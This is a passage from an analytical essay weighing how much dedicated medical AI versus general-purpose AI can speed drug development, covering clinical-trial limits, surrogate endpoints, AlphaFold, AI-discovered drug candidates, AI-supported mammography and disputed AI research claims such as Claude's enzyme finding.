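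A more general system could probably help most with choosing targets. In *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, Anna Greka argues that identifying the right target is what holds drug development back. She wants AI to predict how human cells respond to any disturbance, and she looks for mechanisms shared by seemingly unrelated diseases, so that one discovery could serve several of them. This is a shortage of understanding, and it directly affects the success rate. But her plan also depends on new, high-quality data from cells.

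A system that chose its experiments well would need fewer of them. It could also run many research programmes in parallel, up to the point where they compete for the same patients. If AI produced 1,000 candidate treatments a year but hospitals could find patients for only 100 trials, 900 would wait, and the gain would come from picking the best 100.

Robots already do some laboratory work and could take over more. Kimmel says they still struggle with biology because it requires constant small adjustments in response to faint signals, and because engineers can't yet build anything like the human hand. According to Transformer, robots that can handle a wriggling mouse pup are likely to take years, if not decades. Even perfect robots couldn't speed up experiments that depend on how fast mice grow.

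Drugs that work much better could shorten trials, so Teslo separates success from speed too sharply. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs only a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large, so 1,000 patients would be enough instead of 4,000. Researchers can also see a large effect earlier. Teslo accepts in a footnote that companies sometimes stop a trial early for this reason, but she doesn't think this solves the general problem.

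Safety limits how small a trial can be. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has a 37% chance of seeing no case. With 250 people, the chance is 78%. A very effective drug for a deadly disease may be worth that risk, with monitoring after approval, but a pill that healthy people take for decades probably isn't.

### Surrogate endpoints and the rules for trials

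When the outcome that matters takes years to appear, researchers can sometimes use an earlier measurement in its place, called a surrogate endpoint. Bone density, for example, can stand in for fractures. This shortens the wait for results and affects where companies invest. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that the FDA accepted short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%.

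Researchers first have to show that the surrogate predicts the real outcome. Getting the FDA to qualify bone density took 12 years. The science was ready, and Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process. Companies had the trial results but kept them separately, and none had much reason to pay for a measurement that its rivals could use for free. An AI could analyse the combined data quickly once somebody persuaded the companies to share it.

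A poor surrogate can let useless drugs through. A commenter at Asimov Press worries about companies advertising a benefit they never checked. Someone replying in the same discussion accepts that some drugs would be less effective, as long as patients get more good ones overall. In draft guidance from June 2026, the FDA prefers clinical endpoints, such as survival or fractures, where they are feasible, and calls surrogates "[a]n alternative approach", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

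In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, Amodei asks the FDA and its European counterpart to set standards now for accepting AI methods, so that companies can use them as soon as they work. AI might predict how the body processes a drug, which dose to test and whether the drug is toxic, which would make some animal studies unnecessary. It might also help validate biomarkers and surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and brain diseases. Existing patient data might replace some of the people in a trial's comparison group. He also wants more flexible forms of accelerated approval and less "excessive skepticism" towards treatments that unexpectedly work very well, though he says he doesn't want snake-oil drugs.

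A simple calculation supports part of his case. Regulators usually require that a drug with no effect have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. Suppose that companies test 1,000 drugs in one trial each, and that the drugs that work pass 90% of the time. If 10% of the drugs work, 90 good ones and about 23 useless ones pass, so about a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. If 30% work, 270 good ones and about 18 useless ones pass, and the useless share falls to about 6%. The same trial result therefore deserves more trust when more of the candidates work. The FDA's draft guidance would similarly accept a weaker statistical result in some cases, and it warns that the usual threshold may be too lenient for drugs that seemed unlikely to work. However, regulators would first need evidence from trials that AI had raised the success rate. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) also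 distinguishes a model's prediction from evidence that a drug will help patients.

Teslo agrees that trials need reform but opposes the kind of fix Amodei proposes. According to Transformer, he wants early human trials to require less, while she wants more of them, done faster. She argues that researchers learn how a drug behaves in people from early trials, whereas most AI systems for drug development train on data from animals and cells in a dish. She recommends the Australian system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the researchers only notify the regulator. In the US, the FDA also reviews the plan. In informal interviews, people in the industry told her that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast.

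Amodei and Teslo both want better endpoints, and a government could adopt ideas from each, but the order matters. The simulations that Amodei hopes will replace some tests need human data to learn from, which Teslo's extra trials would supply. If a regulator dropped the tests first, it would cut off that data.

Borfitz (2026) reports in *Insider Views on the FDA's Evolving Relationship with AI* that the FDA is shifting towards real-time clinical trials and rolling out generative AI to help staff review applications. Faster review can save at most the one year that review takes in the pipeline example.

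### A cancer vaccine, nine years after its first trial

A personalised cancer vaccine from Merck and Moderna shows how these limits work in practice. Doctors give it to cancer patients after surgery to stop the disease from coming back. According to Business Today's *Merck, Moderna cancer vaccine clears Phase 3 milestone in melanoma*, the makers look for mutations in a sample of the patient's tumour and encode up to 34 of the resulting markers in a strand of mRNA. The patient's cells make the markers from the mRNA, which prompts the immune system to attack cells that carry them. Each patient gets a different vaccine, so the treatment makes use of the differences between tumours that Javorsky counts as an obstacle.

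When the phase 3 trial succeeded in August 2026, many people in Silicon Valley claimed the vaccine as an AI discovery. Transformer called that a huge stretch, because machine learning had only helped with its development and phase 1 had begun in September 2022, before ChatGPT. DataLookout's copy of the trial registry record strengthens this objection, since it gives a phase 1 start date of 14 August 2017, five years earlier than Transformer's. Phase 2 began on 18 July 2019. Phase 3 appeared on the registry in July 2023, and Fierce Biotech's *Merck, Moderna post phase 3 trial closely watched mRNA cancer vaccine* gave 1 August as its expected start.

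In *IR Insights*, Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel (2026), announced the melanoma vaccine's positive result on 19 August 2026, nine years and five days after phase 1 began. Detailed figures followed in October. According to *Merck/Moderna cancer vaccine cuts melanoma death or recurrence risk by 42%*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, 82.2% of patients who received the vaccine with Merck's immunotherapy Keytruda were free of cancer after two years, compared with 70% of those who received Keytruda alone, a difference of about one patient in eight. Bancel expects a launch in 2027, ten years after the first trial began.

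Faster discovery could not have shortened those nine years, but a better vaccine might have, because the size of this vaccine's effect seems to have saved time in phase 3. Merck (2026) lists October 2029 as the estimated date for completing the main measurement, but the companies had their answer about three years earlier, at a planned interim analysis. An AI that chose the mutations better might have led to a larger effect and an even earlier answer, though researchers would still have had to wait for tumours to return in the comparison group.

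The choice of endpoint also saved time. The trial mainly measured how long patients lived without the cancer returning, and it would not have reported yet if it had waited for deaths. It is still unknown whether patients live longer overall, although Moderna's president says that recurrence-free survival "really is survival in this case", according to BioSpace's *Moderna stock nearly doubles as Merck-partnered mRNA cancer vaccine meets Phase 3*.

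The case also gives Amodei some support on regulation. Phase 2 had already shown a 44% lower risk of recurrence or death, close to the 42% in phase 3. In 2024 the companies asked the FDA about applying on the phase 2 data, and the agency discouraged them. If it had agreed, patients might have had the vaccine a couple of years sooner. But by Teslo's figures about four in ten phase 3 trials fail, and in 2024 nobody could be sure this one would succeed.

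### How much of a lead remains

Several bottlenecks slow both routes equally. Trials that track whether tumours return or bones break have to wait for those events, whichever kind of AI designed the drug. Both routes recruit from the same pool of patients, need enough of them to detect rare side effects, and need somebody to pay for treatments that don't make much money. If a more general system has an advantage, it is most likely to be in choosing targets, planning experiments and making sense of scattered data. It might also invent better surrogate measures and laboratory models, but people would have to validate them against results in patients.

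The pipeline example gives a rough idea of how much time that advantage would save. Suppose that dedicated medical AI halves the 5 years of discovery and animal work, while AGI does that work ten times as fast as now. With 7 years of trials and review, a drug takes 9.5 years on the dedicated route and 7.5 on the general route. AGI therefore saves two years, but only on drugs started after it exists. If AGI is more than two years away, a drug started today with dedicated tools would arrive before the first one from AGI.

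AGI could still produce many more drugs after that. As an invented example, if dedicated AI raised the success rate to 20% and AGI raised it to 30%, 100 candidates a year would yield 20 drugs with dedicated AI and 30 with AGI. The gap could be much wider if choosing targets depends on a breadth of understanding that dedicated systems lack. So AGI's advantage over dedicated AI is probably more in how many diseases it could treat than in how soon it would produce the first cures.

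Reforming trials would help either route. If better endpoints and quicker approvals cut trials and review from 7 years to 3, a drug would take 5.5 years with dedicated AI and 3.5 with AGI. The reform would save four years on either route, twice what AGI would save over dedicated AI.

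## What has dedicated medical AI achieved, and where does it stop?

The comparison of waiting times assumed that dedicated medical AI would halve the work before trials, and the comparison of drug numbers assumed it would double the success rate. Neither assumption was based on experience. Dedicated AI has had one great success in basic biology, AlphaFold, and a solid one in breast screening, but it has achieved much less with drugs.

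### How AlphaFold works

In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis traces the problem of protein structure prediction to Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who argued about 50 years earlier that a protein's amino acid sequence should be enough to work out its shape. AlphaFold 2, which made the breakthrough in 2020, predicts the shape from the sequence in four steps.

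1. It searches databases for similar proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. Suppose that the 30th and 120th amino acids touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them bigger, the protein may stop working unless the other gets smaller. Over millions of years, positions that touch therefore tend to change together, and the program uses these paired changes as hints about the shape.
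2. It builds a table with an entry for every pair of positions, which means 44,850 pairs for a chain of 300 amino acids. A neural network repeatedly passes information between this table and the aligned sequences. Training has taught it to keep the entries geometrically consistent, so that if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C.
3. A second network turns the table into positions in space. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece, and moves and rotates the pieces until they fit together.
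4. The program feeds this draft back to the start and goes through the process again, normally three times. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score, so biologists know which parts of the shape to distrust.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. It is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, and it usually predicts only one shape, although many proteins switch between several.

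Predicting protein structures suited AI for reasons that don't apply to most of medicine. Laboratories had been depositing the structures they measured in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and by 2020 it held about 170,000. The answer is also well defined, because every atom has a position and anyone can measure how far off a prediction is. Predictions could also be tested independently through a competition called CASP, which every two years gives teams only the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, and scientists regard scores around 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

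Hassabis says that DeepMind has since predicted the shapes of all 200 million proteins known to science, and that more than 3 million researchers use the results, which are free. But he says that knowing a protein's structure is "only one small part" of finding a drug.

### Isomorphic Labs has not yet tested a drug in people

A chemist also needs to know where a compound will attach to the protein, and how tightly. AlphaFold 3 helps with the first, since it also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), Isomorphic's own drug design engine goes further and estimates how tightly compounds bind, so chemists can choose which ones are worth making.

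Isomorphic reports that its engine is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins bind to drug-like molecules in the hardest cases, those least like the training data. Nobody has independently replicated the company's benchmark results, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. Even if the results hold up, accurate binding predictions don't help when the drug targets the wrong protein.

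CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reports that Hassabis first promised to have the company's AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025, then in January 2026 moved the date to the end of 2026. He told Fortune that Isomorphic had about 17 drug programmes. When the company raised a further $5 billion in November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced "positive preclinical results" in cancer and immune disease, but it had not yet given any of its drugs to a human.

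Isomorphic started in November 2021 and has already spent five years, as long as the pipeline example allowed for discovery and animal work without AI. The comparison is a bit unfair because the company also had to build its tools, and later drugs may come much faster. But it hasn't yet shown that AI shortens this stage.

### Rentosertib, a drug with an AI-chosen target

The best evidence that dedicated AI can do more than design molecules is rentosertib, an Insilico Medicine drug in trials for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes using one AI system to pick the protein TNIK as the target and another to generate a molecule that blocks it. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the second system worked from the known structure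 of the part of TNIK where the drug attaches.

Insilico took about 18 months to go from looking for a target to choosing a drug candidate. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* gives a reported cost of only about $150,000, but warns that both figures come from the industry itself. The 18 months ended before the drug entered human trials.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Medicine*) reports the drug's phase 2a trial, which followed a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, so each group had about 18 people. Patients also kept taking their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, and the side effects included liver problems and diarrhoea.

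The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. According to AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, this rose by 98.4 ml in patients who took 60 mg once a day, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 ml. In the placebo group it fell by 20.3 ml, with an interval of −116.1 to 75.6 ml. Some accounts describe the 98.4 ml as a gain over placebo, but it is the change since the start of the trial. The gain over placebo is larger, at about 119 ml, though it is also less certain. Half the width of the first interval is 87.5 ml and half the width of the second is 95.9 ml, so the margin of error for the difference is roughly

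√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 ml

That gives a range from about −11 to 249 ml. This is a rough check and not the researchers' own analysis, but the range includes zero, so chance could explain the whole difference between the groups. The 60 mg dose was also the best of three tested in small groups, and picking the best result tends to overstate a drug's effect. The results on quality of life were inconclusive.

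The phase 3 trial should settle the matter. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in September. According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), the trial will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks and should run until the end of 2029. It only partly meets Xu and colleagues' request for a larger, more varied sample from around the world.

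If rentosertib works, AI will deserve a lot of the credit. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, says that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. Success would also show that a dedicated system can select a good target, the task where a more general system is most likely to have an advantage. But it would be only one success, and nobody knows how many other targets proposed by AI have failed.

### Zasocitinib, a strong drug with a disputed label

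The drug closest to approval, zasocitinib, has much better results, but the case for calling it an AI discovery is weaker. It is a daily pill that blocks a protein called TYK2 to treat plaque psoriasis, an immune disease that causes itchy, painful patches of skin. Takeda, which bought the drug from Nimbus Therapeutics, tested it against a placebo and apremilast, an older pill, in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 participants.

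| Result after 16 weeks | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin, first trial | 71% | 32% | 11% |
| Clear or almost clear skin, second trial | 69% | 30% | 13% |
| Complete clearance on the main severity score, first trial | 33% | 3% | 0.7% |
| Complete clearance on the main severity score, second trial | 25% | 4% | 1% |

About two more patients in every five had clear or almost clear skin on zasocitinib than on apremilast. In another phase 3 trial, Takeda compared its pill with Sotyktu, an existing drug from Bristol Myers Squibb. More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The FDA has given zasocitinib priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027. The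 European regulator is reviewing it too.

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reports that Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds to find the pill, combining simulations of molecular physics with machine learning. BioSpace calls the pill "AI-designed", but Peter Tummino, Nimbus's president of research, says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for a compound the company identified in 2020. The software came from Schrödinger, whose chief executive, Ramy Farid, says in Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* that people didn't hear about it "because we weren't calling it AI".

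Researchers already knew that TYK2 was a good target. Computers helped find a molecule that blocks TYK2 while leaving closely related proteins alone, and the trial results suggest that good design can make a big difference to patients. But it's hard to say how much of the design was due to machine learning rather than physics-based calculations or the chemists' judgement. The pill is better evidence for computer-aided chemistry than for AI that understands disease. Getting from an identified compound to an FDA decision will have taken about seven years.

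### Mammograms in Sweden

The MASAI trial provides the clearest measurement of what dedicated AI adds to medical care. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI support.

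The AI system sorted the scans into those needing one reader and those needing two, and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. Like protein folding, mammography suits AI because there are many examples, the task is narrow, and later diagnoses show whether the reading was right.

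The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) calls this a 12% reduction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and they succeeded because the top of the interval, 1.18, is below 1.20.

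Other results were clearer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a detection rate of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly test negative, was 98.5% in both groups.

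The higher sensitivity is good news, but it needs some care. The figure for the AI group comes from dividing the cancers found at screening by all the cancers found:

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

If AI had found the extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have reached 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76) = 78.4%. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from missing fewer that turn up soon afterwards. Per 1,000 women, AI support found 1.4 more cancers but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found in a later screening round. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them only exposes women to treatment they don't need.

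Some results suggest a real benefit. The extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Early detection should find cancers like these, though slow, harmless tumours can look the same. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48). Researchers will have to follow the women for longer to know whether AI-supported screening saves lives.

Because women were randomly assigned to receive AI support, the differences between the groups are unlikely to have another cause. This makes the case for AI much stronger here than for either drug. The benefit comes from radiologists working with AI, not from AI alone. Results from ordinary practice are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a non-randomised German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support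 and 5.7 without it.

Building such tools and getting them used can be slow for reasons unrelated to the AI. Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT, led the development of MIRAI, which uses a mammogram to predict a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. Durana reports in *Can AI Predict Breast Cancer?* that Barzilay's team took nearly two years to get the scans they needed for training, because the US has no large public collection. Researchers have since tested MIRAI on about 2 million mammograms from 48 hospitals in 22 countries. Barzilay says slow changes to medical guidelines are still a big barrier to using it.

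### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

No AI-discovered drug had FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, so any estimate of success has to come from earlier clinical trial phases. The best-known estimate is from a peer-reviewed 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, who counted the molecules from AI-focused companies that had finished a phase by the end of 2023. The table compares their counts with the usual rates that AIAIAI.FYI takes from the FDA. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

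| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Plausible range | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68–97% | about 70% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% | about 33% |

The phase 1 result is encouraging and suggests that AI helps chemists make molecules that the body tolerates well. But phase 1 mainly tests safety, so a drug can pass it without being effective. If the phase 1 success rate really rises from 70% to 88% and nothing else changes, the overall success rate rises by about a quarter, from 10% to 12.5%. Phase 2 matters more because it tests whether a drug works, but ten drugs are too few to tell whether AI improves the success rate there.

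PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a newer and more favourable figure, with 45% of drugs at AI-focused companies advancing from phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry. But it says the clinical data are limited. If those were the true rates, a study would need about 70 AI-discovered drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

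Even a larger sample could mislead. There is no agreed definition of "AI-discovered", so a company can use the label for its best drugs and drop it for the others. Many of these drugs target well-understood proteins, and conventionally discovered drugs for such proteins also succeed more often than average. Companies also decide whether to advance a drug to the next phase partly for business reasons, and a small company with one promising drug has a strong reason to continue.

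Ren Feng, the chief scientific officer of Insilico, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials. Insilico develops drugs with AI, so he has an incentive to claim otherwise.

Executives at large drug companies are also mostly cautious. Rawat reports in *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases* that Vertex Pharmaceuticals had about 50 AI companies search its data on 10,000 compounds, and none of them produced a working drug, though there may have been no drug among those compounds to find.

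Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, is more hopeful. According to Hindustan Times, he thinks that within ten years AI could cut average development time from 12 years to about eight, and he hopes it might raise the share of drugs entering trials that win approval from 8% to 12%. That increase would produce 50% more medicines from the same number of candidates, which would be a great achievement for medicine but far short of a compressed century.

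### Keys without locks

Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. AI is getting better at designing drugs that fit their targets, but most drugs that fail in trials already fit well and fail because the target was the wrong one. Better drug design may even lead companies to crowd around the targets they already know. Bruce Booth, an investor in drug discovery, counts more than 100 programmes against each of the eight most popular targets and expects AI to make the crowding worse.

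To find new drug targets, researchers would like a "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a cell will respond when someone switches a gene on or off. If it worked, they could try thousands of changes on a computer and look for one that makes a diseased cell behave like a healthy one. Several groups have trained large neural networks for this on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells.

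In a sobering 2025 comparison in *Nature Methods*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested five such large models and two other deep-learning models against very simple methods. One test used leukaemia cells in which researchers had boosted 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models could learn from all the single genes and half the pairs, then had to predict the effects of boosting the other pairs.

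The simple method added the two single effects on a logarithmic scale. If boosting gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and boosting gene B triples it, the method predicts that boosting both will make it six times as active. The method uses no knowledge of biology and none of the data on pairs, but its errors were smaller than those of every deep-learning model. When the task was to predict the effects of changing genes that had not been changed in the training data, none of the deep-learning models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of the effects in that data.

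Some developers of these models object that the scoring rewards cautious guesses. Changing one gene barely affects most others, so a guess close to the average scores well even if it misses the few genes that matter. The criticism is fair, and better scoring might show that the models have learned something useful. But the researchers also tested whether the models could spot pairs of genes whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects, where a model that captured how cells work should beat simple addition. The models did no better than assuming that nothing changes.

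Cells lack most of the features that made proteins a good problem for AI. A protein sequence usually has one main shape, but a cell's response depends on the cell's type, its previous activity, and when it is measured. Cell biology also has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, with its decades of carefully determined structures. Whole patients are even harder to model. The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt said at a meeting in Shanghai that there are good computer models for atoms and proteins, "but we don't have good computer models for patients".

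### A thousand AlphaFolds

David Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, accepts that AI can predict a protein's structure well, but says this is "one maybe 1,000th of the kind of problems we face in drug discovery". Angelo (2026) reports in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* that Ricks finds general-purpose language models "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry because they learned from human language. He thinks the answer is "to build more and more models of those narrow prediction problems", which is the dedicated route. Lilly buys AI from several suppliers and would presumably use whatever worked.

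His number also shows how much work that route might take. At the $5 billion per tool in the earlier example, a thousand tools would cost $5 trillion, and the $500 billion general system would be cheaper if medicine needed more than 100 tools. Ricks was speaking loosely, and many of the tools would be much cheaper or could share data. Still, if medicine needs hundreds of tools like AlphaFold, supporters of the general route can fairly ask who will build them all, though whoever does will first need the measurements to train them on.

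## What has general-purpose AI added to medical research?

A thousand narrow tools would need many people to build and run them. Today's general-purpose models can do some of that work, because they can read papers, write code and operate other software. Their results show which parts of research a broad model already helps with, and where it still relies on specialised systems or on people in a laboratory. Because none of these models is AGI, their results can't show what AGI would do for medicine.

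### New uses for existing drugs

Approved drugs are good candidates for new treatments because doctors already know their side effects. Hints that a drug might help with another disease can go unused in the literature for a long time. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) count 22 years between the key findings on ketamine and its new use.

Google's Co-Scientist looks for such hints with a team of AI agents built on Gemini. A scientist describes a research goal, and one agent proposes hypotheses from the literature. Other agents criticise them, compare them in a tournament with chess-style ratings, and rework the winners. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ratings rose the longer the system ran. But AI judged the tournament, so higher ratings don't prove that the ideas were better.

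Human experts only slightly preferred Co-Scientist's answers to those of three ordinary models. They ranked the four systems' answers to 11 research problems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5.

The laboratory tests are more informative. Oncologists chose five of Co-Scientist's top 30 drug suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. One, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a phase 2 trial in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Another, cerivastatin, is a statin that its maker withdrew in 2001 after some patients died of muscle breakdown.

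Gottweis and colleagues then asked for candidates that nobody had tested against this leukaemia. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, worked in some of the cells. The table gives the concentration that produced half the maximum effect, so a lower number means more sensitive cells.

| Cells | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
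| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KG-1a leukaemia cells were 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the control cells, which is promising. But HL-60 and MOLM-13 cells were less sensitive than the control cells, so a dose strong enough to treat those leukaemias might harm healthy cells first. KIRA6 looks at best like a lead for one subtype of leukaemia.

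In a separate test on liver scarring, Co-Scientist proposed three targets and drugs against them. Two of the drugs reduced scarring in organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory.

Robin, built by the San Francisco organisation FutureHouse, also analyses the results of experiments and uses them to choose the next ones. It runs on two general-purpose models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia. Ghareeb and colleagues gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and suggested helping certain cells at the back of the eye swallow debris. After reading about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 drugs that might do this.

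Researchers tested five of the candidates, and a compound called Y-27632 worked. Robin then recommended studying which genes the compound switched on, and proposed more drugs. Researchers tested ten of these, and ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan, did better than Y-27632.

One of the papers Robin had found already showed that Y-27632 had this effect on retinal cells from human donors. Ripasudil blocks the same enzyme, so the new idea was mainly to use this kind of drug for dry macular degeneration. That could still be valuable, since missed connections like this one delay the discovery of new uses for drugs.

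The size of the effect is less certain. Ripasudil increased the swallowing 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis, but only 1.75-fold in a human analysis. Analysts have to decide which cells to count, and their choices can change the result. A gap this large is a reason to keep checking automated analysis by hand.

*Nature* published the Co-Scientist and Robin papers on the same day in May 2026. The published version of *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) adds a test in primary human retinal cells. Nature Asia notes that the treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

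In *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* (2025), Rizvi, Levine and colleagues at Google and Yale adapted Gemma, Google's open general-purpose language model, to analyze single cells. They turned each cell into a "sentence" by listing its genes from most to least active, and trained the model, called C2S-Scale, on more than 50 million cells.

They then used it to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, looking for one that would make tumour cells show more markers to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model predicted that silmitasertib, an experimental cancer drug, would do this. In a cell type that was not in the model's training data, silmitasertib alone had no effect, but together with a low dose of the immune signal it increased the display of markers by about 50%.

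This prediction is impressive because a drug that works only in one setting is hard to find by ordinary screening. But it is a single success in cultured cells. The *Nature Methods* comparison, in which virtual-cell models did worse than simple addition, did not include C2S-Scale, and this result doesn't show how it would have done there.

### How much did the AI work out for itself?

General models are trained on a great deal of text, so it can be hard to tell whether a result is a new discovery or was already in that text. Co-Scientist's most famous result has this problem. Researchers at Imperial College London had worked out, but not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance spread between very different bacteria. Within two days Co-Scientist proposed the same answer, that the pieces of DNA attach to the tails of various phages, the viruses that infect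 bacteria.

However, members of the same group had published much of the answer in a 2023 paper, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. Co-Scientist still had to infer that tails from different phages would carry the DNA into different species.

A more bitter dispute began on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and told them to search for interesting new ones. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20, work that would take an expert weeks or months, according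 to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

One agent found repeating DNA next to one of these genes in jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses. The layout resembles CRISPR, so Amodei told the UN Security Council that the system might be a new way to edit genes, though he called the finding preliminary. The company's scientists have confirmed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules in bacteria. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or determined what the system does, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*.

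Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a report from *The New York Times*, gives his account. He found the enzymes in 2022, and a company he advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. His group, which nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons," had not yet published the work.

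The group also used Claude regularly. Mestre gave it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. He says the group had identified the repeats more than a year earlier, using data from a 2022 experiment, and had shared this with Claude too. Anthropic's agents used the same data. Messages and other records reviewed by the newspaper seem to show that Claude was heavily involved in his research.

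Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts and that its biologists can't see them. It also said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre has since told CNN he can't show that anyone took his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says it is more plausible that the search involved more human direction and prior knowledge than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

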